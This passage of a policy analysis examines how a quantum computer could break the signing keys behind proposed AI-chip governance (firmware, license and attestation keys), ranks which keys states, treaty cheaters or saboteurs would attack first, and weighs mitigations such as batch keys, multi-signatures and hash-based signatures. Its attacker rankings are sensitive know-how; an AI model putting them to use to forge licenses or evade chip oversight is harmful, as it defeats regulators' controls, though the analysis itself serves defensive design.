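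The NSA explains its urgency by noting that firmware-signing algorithms are often "locked in for the life of a system." The boot ROM contains the code that checks the signature, and if that code supports only RSA, no update can add another scheme. The fuses are also permanent. NVIDIA's *Enable Secure Boot for Pre-UEFI Phases*, a guide to its IGX industrial computers, warns that the list of approved keys cannot change once the device maker has set the fuse. Spare keys in the fuses help only if a quantum computer can't break them either.

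A manufacturer could add a post-quantum check to the firmware that runs after the boot ROM. This would protect the later stages from an attacker who could forge only those stages. But the boot ROM would still accept any first stage with a valid RSA signature, so an attacker who recovered that key could sign a first stage without the new check. To prevent this, the protection has to begin in the boot ROM, which nobody can replace.

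This is why NSA (2026) tells owners to plan to replace hardware where necessary. Slides published by the National Cryptologic Foundation give a lead time of a decade for many such systems, because a hardware root of trust must stay secure for as long as the hardware is in use.

Not everyone considers this urgent. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, one participant proposed the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for the danger of fixing trusted keys at manufacture. Another doubted that anyone would install firmware with a forged 2025 signature on a computer in 2035. The objection is fair for an office PC, which will probably have been scrapped by then and whose owner doesn't want to run forged firmware.

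This argument is less persuasive for AI chips. A chip sold at the end of 2026 and used for five years will still be running at the end of 2031, three years after IonQ's roadmap date for a machine the size of its code-breaking design. That machine would be too slow to worry most owners of RSA-3072 keys, but a fast-clock machine built by the same date would be fast enough. Chips under export controls may also stay in service longer than usual because their owners cannot easily buy replacements. Those owners also have the most to gain from firmware that bypasses a regulator's limits.

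## Assessing license-signing keys

An attacker who recovers a license-signing key can run unlicensed chips without changing their firmware. The attacker signs forged licenses with the key, and the chips accept them as the regulator's.

Licensing for AI chips is still a proposal, so no regulator is known to hold a license-signing key. Designers can still decide how much damage a broken key would do.

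### The proposals

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a license, the license was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build strong enough hardware. In the meantime, a firmware update could deliver an early version to chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling.

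Petrie's firmware proposal describes such a version in detail. The chip needs to verify its firmware, refuse old releases, and have some memory that its owner can't rewrite. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's documentation that the H100 has all three features, but he could not tell how much protected memory is free for recording used licenses. In 2024, he roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends licensing through firmware to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though it does not present this as perfect security.

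Petrie's later design puts thousands of license-checking circuits in each chip and is meant to survive physical attacks that would defeat firmware. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce rules besides licensing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a second processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip passes through the second processor, which can enforce a set of rules. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists licensing as one possible rule, under which a chip would need an unexpired license to run computations of a certain size. A forged license would defeat that rule but not the others, such as a required safety evaluation during large training runs.

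None of this hardware is in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical."

### What laws and products require now

A license here is a file that a chip checks before it will run. In export control, the word usually means a government's permission to ship a chip. No US law requires the file kind, and no AI chip on sale is publicly known to need one from a regulator.

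The Chip Security Act would not change that. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval it needed from a lawmaker, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by December 4.

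The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, under rules set by the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. It would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism would have to use techniques that were feasible when the act became law, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required location verification.

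A license check alone would not meet this requirement, because it can stop a diverted chip from running but doesn't reveal the diversion. If the department chose electronic location checks, those checks would probably rely on the chips' device keys. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America.

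On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

The closest commercial comparison is Intel On Demand, which lets owners of some Xeon server processors pay to switch on extra features. Intel issues a signed activation file, the owner loads it, and the processor checks it before enabling the feature. A governance license would work similarly, except that an AI chip would stop without one, whereas a Xeon still runs without the paid features. The stakes are also lower with Intel On Demand because a forged activation file only costs Intel a sale, so governments have little reason to use scarce quantum computer time to forge one.

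### What a license contains

A license in Petrie's firmware proposal has four parts, and the chip checks each of them:

| Part | What the chip checks |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | It matches the chip's own identity, which the owner can't easily change |
| License number | It is higher than the number of any license the chip has already used |
| Allowance | It is a reasonable amount, for example not a negative number |
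| Signature | It is valid for the other three parts under the regulator's public key |

If all four checks succeed, the chip records the license number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second, that is about a week of continuous use. The allowance replaces an expiry date, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests counting operations or memory transfers instead of clock cycles, and letting an unlicensed chip run at reduced capacity rather than stop.

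The license number prevents an owner from using the same license twice only if the chip keeps a record of used numbers. Fuses are the safest place for this record, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. In that case, the regulator would have to issue fewer, larger licenses.

A chip without enough protected memory could use a one-time number, or nonce, instead. The chip generates a random number and gives it to its owner, who sends it to the regulator. The regulator signs a license containing that number, and the chip accepts only that license, so old licenses fail. This also prevents owners from stockpiling licenses in case the regulator later stops issuing them.

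In Petrie's embedded design, every license-checking circuit starts with no allowance when the power comes on, generates a 128-bit nonce, and needs its own license. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licenses per circuit per day. The regulator would then sign 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second.

In both designs, the owner carries messages between the chip and the regulator, so a chip can work in a data center with no internet connection. But the chip can tell who sent a license only by checking the signature.

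### What one broken key allows

The attacker first needs the public key. In the firmware proposal, anyone can read it from the firmware file unless the manufacturer has encrypted the file. In the embedded design, a regulator couldn't keep the key secret just by not publishing it. Petrie proposes the elliptic-curve signature scheme ECDSA, which lets anyone with a signed license calculate a few candidates for the public key and use a second license to identify the right one.

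Petrie doesn't specify a curve, but even a P-384 key would take a superconducting quantum computer only about 1.5 hours.

The attacker can then write licenses on an ordinary computer. For the firmware design, they fill in the chip's identity, an unused license number and an allowance. A single license could cover years of continuous use unless the firmware limits the allowance, in which case the attacker can sign more licenses.

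The embedded design requires an attacker to forge more licenses, but that makes it no harder to defeat by forgery. Under Petrie's assumptions, a company with 10,000 chips would need 20 million forged licenses a day, or about 230 a second, which one ordinary server could produce. The thousands of circuits make physical tampering much harder, but they add no protection against forged licenses if they all trust the same key.

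The regulator would see none of these licenses, because the owner can answer the chip's requests without contacting anyone. The chip would still have its own device key and approved firmware, so it could produce a genuine attestation that passes every check described earlier. The regulator would have to ask for more evidence, such as a signed record of the licenses the chip has used, and compare that record with the licenses it had issued.

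Forging a license also takes less skill than forging firmware, since the attacker doesn't have to understand or modify the manufacturer's code. In Petrie's firmware design, forged firmware that skips the license check would achieve the same result, but the superconducting machine would need about 14 hours to break an RSA-3072 firmware key. In the embedded design, forged firmware wouldn't help, because the circuits check licenses themselves.

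An attacker could also use a license-signing key for sabotage. The firmware design rejects any license whose number is not higher than the last one used. Someone who broke into a competitor's data center could load a forged license with the highest possible number, and the chips would reject every later license from the regulator.

### How far a break spreads

The simplest design uses a single license key for all chips. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches, so that an attacker who steals one can't license the whole fleet. This also limits the damage from an attacker with a quantum computer, but how much depends on which chips the attacker owns.

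Suppose the regulator divides the model fleet into 50 batches of 20,000 chips, by country or by date of manufacture. A company wants to run 10,000 chips without permission, and all the license keys are P-384. The times below are calculated from the earlier estimates.

| Design | Keys to break | Superconducting machine | Trapped-ion machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all chips | 1 | 1.5 hours | 200 days |
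| One key per batch, all 10,000 chips from one batch | 1 | 1.5 hours | 200 days |
| One key per batch, chips from all 50 batches | 50 | 3 days | 27 years |
| One key pair per chip | 10,000 | 20 months | 5,500 years |
| Live requests, one key for all chips | 1 | 1.5 hours | 200 days |
| One symmetric secret per chip | None that Shor's algorithm can recover | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Batch keys help most when the quantum computer is slow and the attacker's chips come from many batches. A company that bought its chips in one large order might have to break only one or two keys. If the regulator assigns keys by country, a smuggler who diverts chips from one country needs to break only that country's key.

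Batch keys are also harder to build into some designs than others. Petrie prefers to hardwire the public key into the circuit, because somebody could misconfigure a key written after manufacture. But changing a hardwired key means changing part of the pattern the factory uses to print the chip, so hardwiring suits a few large batches better than many small ones.

**A key pair for each chip.** The regulator would hold a million private keys, and each chip would store its own public key, which the factory would have to write after printing the chip. An attacker would then have to break a separate key for each chip, as with device keys. This is by far the strongest option in the table for a regulator who must use elliptic-curve signatures, but it wouldn't stop someone with a few hundred chips and a fast quantum computer.

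Even if the chip sends a new nonce with each license request, an attacker with the private key can sign a license for that nonce as easily as the regulator can. Requiring the chip to connect to the regulator's server over the internet doesn't prevent forgery either if the chip recognizes the server by another RSA or elliptic-curve signature, because the attacker can break that key too.

Petrie's AES circuits, which share symmetric secret keys with the regulator, avoid the quantum attack. If every circuit has its own secret, an attacker who extracts one from the silicon can't use it on another circuit. The regulator's database of secrets is the greater danger, because a thief who copied it could unlock the whole fleet. For a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and a 256-bit secret per circuit, the database would take up only 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

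Petrie also sketches a circuit that uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 random bits with the regulator, and each license has to supply 50 of them, chosen at random by the circuit. After five years of roughly monthly licenses, an attacker who had kept them all might know half the bits. With a one-second delay per attempt, Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of one license would take about a year. It might take only about three weeks if the circuit chose new bits after each wrong guess, because the attacker would already know most of the bits in some choices. A quantum computer would not speed up the guessing, since the circuit limits how often an attacker can try.

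A chip can combine several of these circuits. If half of them used ECDSA and half used AES or a post-quantum signature, an attacker who broke the ECDSA key could satisfy only the ECDSA half. The others would halt the functions they control, and the chip would produce faulty results. The attacker would still have to defeat those circuits physically or find another flaw. Petrie also suggests that several authorities sign each license.

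### Storm-0558

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email with forged access tokens. An access token is a small signed file that lets its holder into a server, much as a license lets a chip run. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, found that one signing key from 2016 had given the group access to mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

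The group stole Microsoft's signing key rather than calculating it, but Microsoft never established how the theft happened. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that the attacker had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography, and was still investigating nine months later. A regulator who found forged licenses might have just as much trouble telling whether the signing key had been stolen or calculated.

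The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had published a shared list of the active keys for its consumer and business systems, but its software didn't properly distinguish between the two kinds of key. Business mail servers therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which let the group get into essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

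Batch keys for chips could fail in the same way. A manufacturer that wanted to ship one firmware file to every country might include all 50 public keys in it. Unless each chip also checked which batch it belonged to, it would accept a license signed with any of the 50 private keys. Dividing the fleet would then weaken security, because an attacker could choose whichever key was easiest to steal or break.

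Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. The key stayed active, and Microsoft had no system to warn staff that an active key was getting old. A chip regulator would also be tempted to leave a working key in place, since a mistake during replacement could halt every chip that depends on it.

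The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert it had built on a mailbox-access log that came only with a more expensive Microsoft subscription. Microsoft's systems had not issued the forged tokens, but its mail servers had recorded their use. A smuggled chip that runs offline leaves no such record with the regulator.

Microsoft could also cut off the attackers quickly, because its own servers checked the tokens. It invalidated the key within about a week of the State Department's warning, and the group almost immediately went back to phishing for passwords. A license regulator can stop using a broken key, but a chip with that public key wired into its circuits will keep accepting forged licenses for as long as the chip works.

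## Ranking the keys for a given attacker

The first key attacked would depend on whether the attacker is a state that wants restricted chips to run, a country that wants to deceive inspectors or a saboteur. A witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the tactics of anyone with a quantum computer would depend on their objective.

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of chip-governance keys. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, but ranks mechanisms by feasibility and doesn't compare keys. The scores below are therefore new estimates based on the chip designs and machine times described earlier. Another analyst could reasonably score some keys differently.

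Ansari's analysis suggests why the shared keys matter most. Even a nation-state couldn't afford to probe or edit thousands of chips one at a time, so Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. An attacker who breaks a shared key can reach as many chips without access to the factory.

### Five questions about each key

Each question has a score from 0 to 3, and a higher score makes the key more attractive to an attacker.

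1. **How many chips does the key cover?** The whole fleet scores 3, 100,000 chips score 2, and one chip scores 0.
2. **How long does a forgery stay useful if nobody notices it?** The life of the chip, or a decade or more, scores 3. A forgery that a firmware update can end scores 2, and one that lasts only until the verifier next downloads genuine data scores 1.
3. **How hard is the key to replace?** A key fixed permanently in every chip scores 3. The score is 2 if the manufacturer has to issue new certificates for many chips, and 1 if it can update the verifiers or give up a single chip.
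4. **How hard is the forgery to notice?** A forgery that passes every normal check scores 3. One that only the manufacturer's own records would expose scores 2, and one that a standard check or a public record can expose scores 1.
5. **How quickly can the machine break the key?** Up to two hours scores 3, up to a day scores 2, up to 100 days scores 1, and anything longer scores 0.

The table assumes the superconducting machine, an RSA-3072 firmware key and P-384 for every other key. It also assumes that the license public key is hardwired into the chip, as in Petrie's embedded design.

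| Key | Chips covered | Life of a forgery | Hard to replace | Hard to notice | Quick to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License-signing | 3 (all) | 3 (life of the chip) | 3 (fixed in the chip) | 3 (regulator sees nothing) | 3 (1.5 hours) |
| Firmware-signing | 3 (all) | 3 (life of the chip) | 3 (fixed in the chip) | 1 (attestation can reveal it) | 2 (14 hours) |
| Intermediate | 2 (100,000) | 3 (a decade or more) | 2 (new certificates for 100,000 chips) | 2 (only the manufacturer's key records reveal it) | 3 (1.5 hours) |
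| Root | 3 (all) | 3 (a decade or more) | 1 (verifier update) | 1 (status check can reveal it) | 3 (1.5 hours) |
| Reference-value | 3 (all) | 1 (until the next download) | 1 (verifier update) | 1 (public list reveals it) | 3 (1.5 hours) |
| Device | 0 (one) | 2 (until an update, on AMD chips) | 1 (loss of one chip) | 3 (passes if used for one chip) | 3 (1.5 hours) |

A simple total would be misleading because some attackers don't care about every question. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the two extremes. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend a great deal and don't mind being discovered.

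Each attacker below therefore has a set of weights. A question counts double if it matters a lot to that attacker and not at all if it doesn't matter. Each set adds up to six, so the highest possible score is 18.

| Attacker | Chips covered | Life of a forgery | Hard to replace | Hard to notice | Quick to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State running restricted chips | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Party hiding computing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
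| Outsider disrupting chips | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For example, when the attacker is the state, the firmware-signing key scores 3 for chips covered, 6 for the life of a forgery, 6 for difficulty of replacement and 2 for speed, for a total of 17. The results leave out any key that can't do what the attacker wants, however high its score.

| Key | State running restricted chips | Party hiding computing | Outsider disrupting chips |
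|---|---|---|---|
| License-signing | **18** | 18, if licenses limit computing | 18, in one proposed design |
| Firmware-signing | 17 | Only with a second key | **17** |
| Intermediate | No use | **15** | 14 |
| Root | No use | 14 | 14 |
| Reference-value | No use | No use alone | 12 |
| Device | No use | 13 | 7 |

The bold scores mark the key to break first in each case below. If regulators adopted licensing that used a single elliptic-curve key for all chips, that key could rank first in all three columns.

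### A state that wants its chips to run

Petrie's most demanding threat model is a nation-state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. It may have helped design or manufacture them, and may know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses.

The chips on sale today run without a regulator's permission, so this state wouldn't need to break any key. If the chips required licenses, the state would start with the license-signing key. Forged certificates and reference values wouldn't help, since their only use is to deceive a verifier.

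The firmware-signing key is a close second target where firmware checks the license, and it can become the first if the regulator uses a separate license key for each batch. If the state bought chips from many batches on the black market, it would then have many license keys to break. The superconducting machine needs 14 hours for the firmware key and 1.5 hours for each license key, so the firmware key is quicker once the chips come from ten or more batches. On the small cat-qubit machine, which needs 11 days for the firmware key, the two routes take the same time at about 50 batches. Forged firmware wouldn't help against Petrie's embedded design, so there the state would have to break the license key for every batch.

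The license key would also score lower if its public half were in the firmware and the chip refused, as CNAS proposes, to run outdated firmware. The regulator could then replace the key through a firmware update. Without that refusal, the score would stay the same, because a state openly defying the regulator won't install the update.

### A party that wants to hide computing

Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computing each does on its declared chips. Each chip's firmware logs the chip's work, and the chip signs the log for inspectors. One country wants to exceed the limit without getting caught.

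The country would attack an intermediate key first. That key is enough by itself if the firmware only records computing, because the country could leave the approved firmware on its chips and give inspectors invented logs, signed with false device keys that it had certified with the intermediate key. If the firmware also enforced the limit, the country would need the firmware-signing key too. If the limit worked through license allowances, the country would attack the license key first, because forged licenses leave the chips' attestations genuine.

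The root key scores one point less than an intermediate key because of the status check. If the inspectors' software works offline and can't make that check, the root key outscores the intermediate key 16 to 15.

If the inspectors compared each chip's public key with their own list, only device keys would still work for the attacker. The score of 13 overstates how useful these keys are to the attacker, because it rates them one at a time, and falsifying the logs of 10,000 chips would take about 20 months.

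Quantum forgery would also undermine the security standard that Ansari recommends for treaties. Ansari argues that a treaty chip doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. Inspectors could detect drilling this way, but a country that forges a certificate never touches the chip, so they would find nothing wrong with it.

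None of these keys would help a country hide a data center, because inspectors don't ask for attestations from chips they don't know about.

### An outsider that wants to disrupt chips

Petrie's design goals include preventing anyone from using the license-checking circuits to block legitimate work. An attacker trying to do this wants to affect as many chips as possible for as long as possible, and cares little about being discovered once the damage is done.

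For chips on sale today, the firmware-signing key ranks first. Forged firmware could stop a chip from working and, by raising its version counter, make it reject the manufacturer's repairs. A license-signing key would score one point higher, but only with Petrie's firmware-based licenses, under which a forged license can lock the regulator out of a chip. In the embedded design, a forged license can only give the chip more time to run.

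The five questions leave out whether the attacker can get a forgery to its target. To install firmware or load a license, an outsider would first have to break into the chip owner's computers. An outsider who couldn't do that might choose an intermediate key instead. If forged chips certified with that key appeared, the manufacturer might have to revoke it, and 100,000 genuine chips would fail their checks too. Those chips would still run, but customers and regulators who relied on attestation would have reason to distrust them.

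Petrie also describes ways to disrupt licensed chips without breaking any key. An attacker could cut the connection to the licensing authority until the chips' allowances ran out, or destroy every copy of the license-signing key, which would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends longer-lasting licenses against the first and backups in several places against the second. If someone destroyed every copy of an elliptic-curve private key, a quantum computer could recover it from the public key.

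### How far the order depends on the scores

One test is to change a single score in the first table by one point and see which key comes first.

- **The state:** The license key leads by only one point. Two of the possible changes put the firmware key first, and three produce a tie.
- **The party to an agreement:** Three changes put the root ahead of the intermediate key. Three others leave the intermediate key tied for first place, twice with the root and once with a device key.
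- **The outsider:** No change displaces the firmware key from first place among the keys in use today.

The weights matter less. If every question counts equally, the license key still comes first for the state, by 15 points to 12, and the intermediate key still leads the root for the party to an agreement, by 12 to 11. For the outsider, the firmware key ties with an intermediate key at 12, but only because equal weights add points for stealth, which this attacker doesn't need.

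The type of quantum computer matters mainly when an attacker needs several keys. On the small cat-qubit machine, every key loses one point for speed, so their ranking stays the same. The trapped-ion machine is too slow for any plan that requires breaking dozens of keys.

The precise totals are therefore quite uncertain. It is safer to rely on the facts that determine which keys are useful to the attacker at all, such as whether the chip requires a license and whether inspectors have their own list of device keys.

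### Whether the owner would risk a forgery

Cloudflare expects breaking a key to be slow and expensive on the first neutral-atom machines. It argues that the owner of such a machine would therefore attack long-lived keys first, because they give lasting access. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, warns that breaking even one key a month could be catastrophic. He considers hardware attestation especially exposed because he has heard of no progress in moving its root keys to post-quantum signatures, and he now plans to treat it as little more than a backup defense.

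Cloudflare also says that the owner of a fast machine might instead use it only to decrypt messages already intercepted and stored. The senders would have no way to notice, whereas every forged signature risks discovery. Sophie Schmieg of Google compares this to the Allies' success against Enigma, Germany's cipher machine in the Second World War. The Allies were careful about how they acted on the messages they read, so that Germany wouldn't learn they had broken the cipher.

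The comparison is a good reason to expect few forgeries at first, but it is weaker evidence that the computer's owner will leave governance keys alone. A superconducting machine could break all 14 shared keys in the model fleet in about 33 hours and then go back to decrypting messages. Breaking a key leaves nothing to detect, and the computer's owner can keep the private key until it is worth using. *Quantum Attack Game Theory*, a 2026 essay about Bitcoin, predicts that attackers will stockpile keys this way before revealing themselves.

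Decryption also needs far more machine time than forgery, because modern web connections normally use a fresh key each time. Ivezic (2026), in *Cloudflare Joins Google*, argues that bulk decryption would take orders of magnitude more quantum computing for much less strategic benefit. A machine that breaks 55 P-256 keys a day could read about 20,000 recorded connections a year, which would be valuable against a few chosen targets but useless for mass surveillance. The supply of messages it could read is also shrinking. Cloudflare reports that more than 65% of the human traffic it handles already uses post-quantum encryption.

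The risk of exposure also differs among the three attackers. A state that uses forged licenses on chips in its own offline data center risks the least, because nobody outside sees them. A country that gives inspectors forged certificates leaves them with evidence they can keep and re-examine years later. Sabotage by an outsider is the most conspicuous, although the victims might suspect a stolen key before a quantum computer.

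#### If the machine becomes public

These arguments assume that the owner can keep the machine secret. Parker (2023) considered such secrecy extremely unlikely in *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*. A secret project would have to outspend a well-funded industry and hire from a small group of well-known experts, whose disappearance from public research would attract attention. Parker estimated that the machine might also need 125 megawatts. He expected commercial machines to become useful before anyone could break encryption, which would give the public some warning.

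In April 2026, however, Cloudflare saw no reason to expect progress to stay public and pointed out that Google had already withheld its latest circuits. Cloudflare's view is now a better guide than Parker's, because Parker was writing when experts did not expect a CRQC before the 2030s.

Parker expected most organizations to upgrade their encryption quickly once people knew about the machine. Its owner would then have less reason to hide it and fewer new messages to read. But nobody can upgrade a firmware or license public key that is fixed in a chip, so the keys that score highest for difficulty of replacement would still be worth breaking after many other targets were gone.

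### Other uses for the machine

Cryptocurrency is the most obvious rival use. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and exposed to a quantum attack. According to *Quantum Attack Game Theory*, 1,156 keys protect about 540,000 of the exposed, seemingly dormant coins, an average of 467 per key. At the prices in the essay, each of those keys is worth about $36 million on paper. Google's machine could break them all in about two weeks.

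The Bitcoin an attacker could steal instead gives a rough price for the machine's time. Breaking a P-384 governance key takes about as long as breaking five Bitcoin keys, together worth about $180 million. Breaking the RSA-3072 firmware key takes as long as breaking 47, worth about $1.7 billion. The thief would receive much less, because selling so many coins would push down the price. According to the essay, a quick sale probably couldn't raise more than $10 billion.

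These sums exaggerate the cost of attacking governance keys with a fast machine. Its owner could break a license key in an hour and a half and then return to Bitcoin, where the coins would almost certainly still be there. On the trapped-ion machine, breaking a single P-384 key would delay the Bitcoin theft by more than six months. In that time, a competitor might take the coins, or the Bitcoin community might make them impossible to spend. The owner would have to value the governance key highly to accept that delay. A state with 10,000 restricted chips might do so, because a forged license would unlock $300 million worth of hardware at an assumed $30,000 per chip.

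Governments may not be interested in stealing bitcoins. *Quantum computers will not steal your bitcoins, even if they can* argues that an intelligence service would never reveal its quantum computer for a theft, because decrypting foreign secrets and breaking into foreign systems would be worth far more. On that view, a government would choose between governance keys and its other intelligence targets, and only a company or criminal group would weigh governance keys against Bitcoin. Parker adds that legitimate work such as drug design and materials science could earn billions of dollars, so even a government would give up a lot by reserving its machine for breaking codes.

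### Cheaper routes

An attacker may not need a quantum computer. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare says that attackers look for the easiest way in and that ordinary security failures still give them plenty of easy options. She therefore expects them to reserve the first quantum computers for a few especially valuable keys. The same reasoning applies to chips. CNAS noted in 2024 that smugglers were already moving AI chips past export controls, and an attacker might find it easier to steal a signing key than to compute it with a quantum computer.

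Ranking the keys by risk of theft gives a different order from the one in the tables, because that risk depends on how well the holder protects the key. A manufacturer can keep a root key offline and use it only a few times a year, but a regulator that issues licenses every day has to keep its signing key readily accessible. If both keys are P-384, a quantum computer would take the same time to break either one.

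## Splitting trust so that one broken key is not enough

A regulator worried about theft of its signing key can divide the key among several holders, so that a thief has to steal from more than one of them. This makes sense for a frequently used license-signing key, but it does not protect against a quantum computer.

### Why a shared key is still one key

In a threshold signature, several holders sign jointly using shares of a single private key. Take the toy RSA key from earlier, whose public key is the pair 33 and 3 and whose private key is 7. One holder gets the number 3 and another gets 4, which add up to 7, but neither sees the 7 itself. To sign a message whose fingerprint is 4, the first holder raises 4 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 31. The second raises 4 to the fourth power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 and dividing by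 33 leaves a remainder of 16, the same signature that the undivided key produced.

A thief would need both shares, but an attacker with a quantum computer would factor 33, which is still public, and calculate the 7 without either share. Practical schemes can let any three of five holders sign, but the chip still checks the signature against one public key, so the attacker has only one key to break.

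In an independent multi-signature, each holder has a complete key pair. The chip stores all the public keys, checks each signature separately and counts how many are valid. Under a three-of-five rule, the attacker has to break three keys. The times below are for 256-bit keys on secp256k1 and use the ten-day projection for 26,000 neutral atoms and the 18-minute estimate for Google's superconducting machine.

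| Rule | What a thief must steal | Neutral-atom machine | Superconducting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | One key | 10 days | 18 minutes |
| Threshold signature, any three of five shares | Three shares | 10 days | 18 minutes |
| Independent multi-signature, any three of five keys | Three keys | 30 days | 54 minutes |

The attack may take less than 54 minutes. If the keys are on the same curve, the attacker can perform the first half of Shor's algorithm once and reuse the result, which cuts the total to 36 minutes. Three machines working in parallel would finish in 18 minutes.

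Extra keys of the same kind increase the attacker's work only in proportion to their number. To keep the superconducting machine busy for five years, a regulator would have to put 146,000 signatures on every license. Shor's algorithm cannot recover a post-quantum key however long the machine runs, so adding one forces the attacker to find a different method.

A post-quantum key stops a quantum attacker only if the attacker can't collect enough signatures without it. If a three-of-five rule covers four elliptic-curve keys and one post-quantum key, the attacker can break three of the elliptic-curve keys and ignore the post-quantum one. There must be fewer breakable keys than required signatures, so at most two of the five can be elliptic-curve keys. If one of the holders might be the attacker, the limit falls to one, because that holder can already sign with their own key.

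Some ways of combining signatures also undo the benefit of splitting trust. MuSig2, a scheme popular with Bitcoin developers, merges the holders' public keys into one to save space, so anyone who breaks the merged key can sign for the whole group. Other compact schemes rely on EdDSA or pairing-based cryptography, both of which Shor's algorithm breaks. Both also appear in the NSA's December list of algorithms to look for, as Garrett quotes it, though he cautions that the NSA may leave an algorithm off its approved list without thinking it insecure.

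### Requiring two families of signature

ML-DSA has been a US standard only since 2024, and a manufacturer may not want to trust it alone. It can sign each firmware release twice, once with P-384 and once with ML-DSA, and design the chip to require both signatures. Until a CRQC exists, a forger has to defeat both schemes, so a flaw in ML-DSA alone wouldn't be enough to forge a release.

Once a CRQC exists, an attacker could break the P-384 half in about 90 minutes on the superconducting machine, leaving security almost entirely dependent on the ML-DSA half. The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December could weaken the classical half sooner. The companies say the post-quantum standards use different mathematics that does not share these weaknesses. Valsorda regards RSA and P-384 as a stopgap at best.

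The classical signature is therefore a backup that may fail while the chip is still in use. Two post-quantum signatures, one based on lattices and one on hash functions, would still give two layers of protection after the first CRQC arrives.

Two signatures take up more room than one, since a P-384 signature is 96 bytes long and an ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627. This hardly matters for firmware files of many megabytes, but it matters more for Petrie's embedded licenses, because a million chips would need 2 billion licenses a day. The signatures alone would grow from about 190 gigabytes a day to more than 9 terabytes. The boot ROM would also need code for both schemes, and nobody could correct a bug in that code after manufacture. If the manufacturer lost either private key, it could not issue another release.

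The design fails if a chip accepts either signature instead of requiring both. An attacker could then remove the post-quantum signature, forge the other one and present the file as an older type. The chip must reject any file with only one signature, even if its header marks it as a type that needs only one.

### Hash-based keys for what nobody can replace

Hash-based signatures are the most cautious choice for a permanent key. RSA, elliptic-curve and ML-DSA signatures already depend on a hash function to fingerprint the message, so a hash-based scheme adds no new kind of mathematical assumption.

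The simplest version works for a single message. The signer picks two random secrets for each bit of a 256-bit fingerprint, 512 secrets in all, and publishes the hash of each one. To sign a message, the signer reveals the first secret in each pair where the message's fingerprint has a 0 and the second where it has a 1. The verifier hashes the revealed secrets and compares the results with the published hashes. To forge a signature on a different message, an attacker would have to find inputs that match the hashes of unrevealed secrets, which even a quantum computer cannot do in a useful time.

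The signer must never use these secrets twice. Signing a second message would reveal some of the remaining secrets, and a forger could combine the two revealed sets to sign a different message. LMS and XMSS use a more compact form of one-time key and join many of them in a tree of hashes, with one short public key at the top. The signer must track which one-time keys have been used. SLH-DSA doesn't require this tracking, but its signatures range from about 8 to 50 kilobytes.

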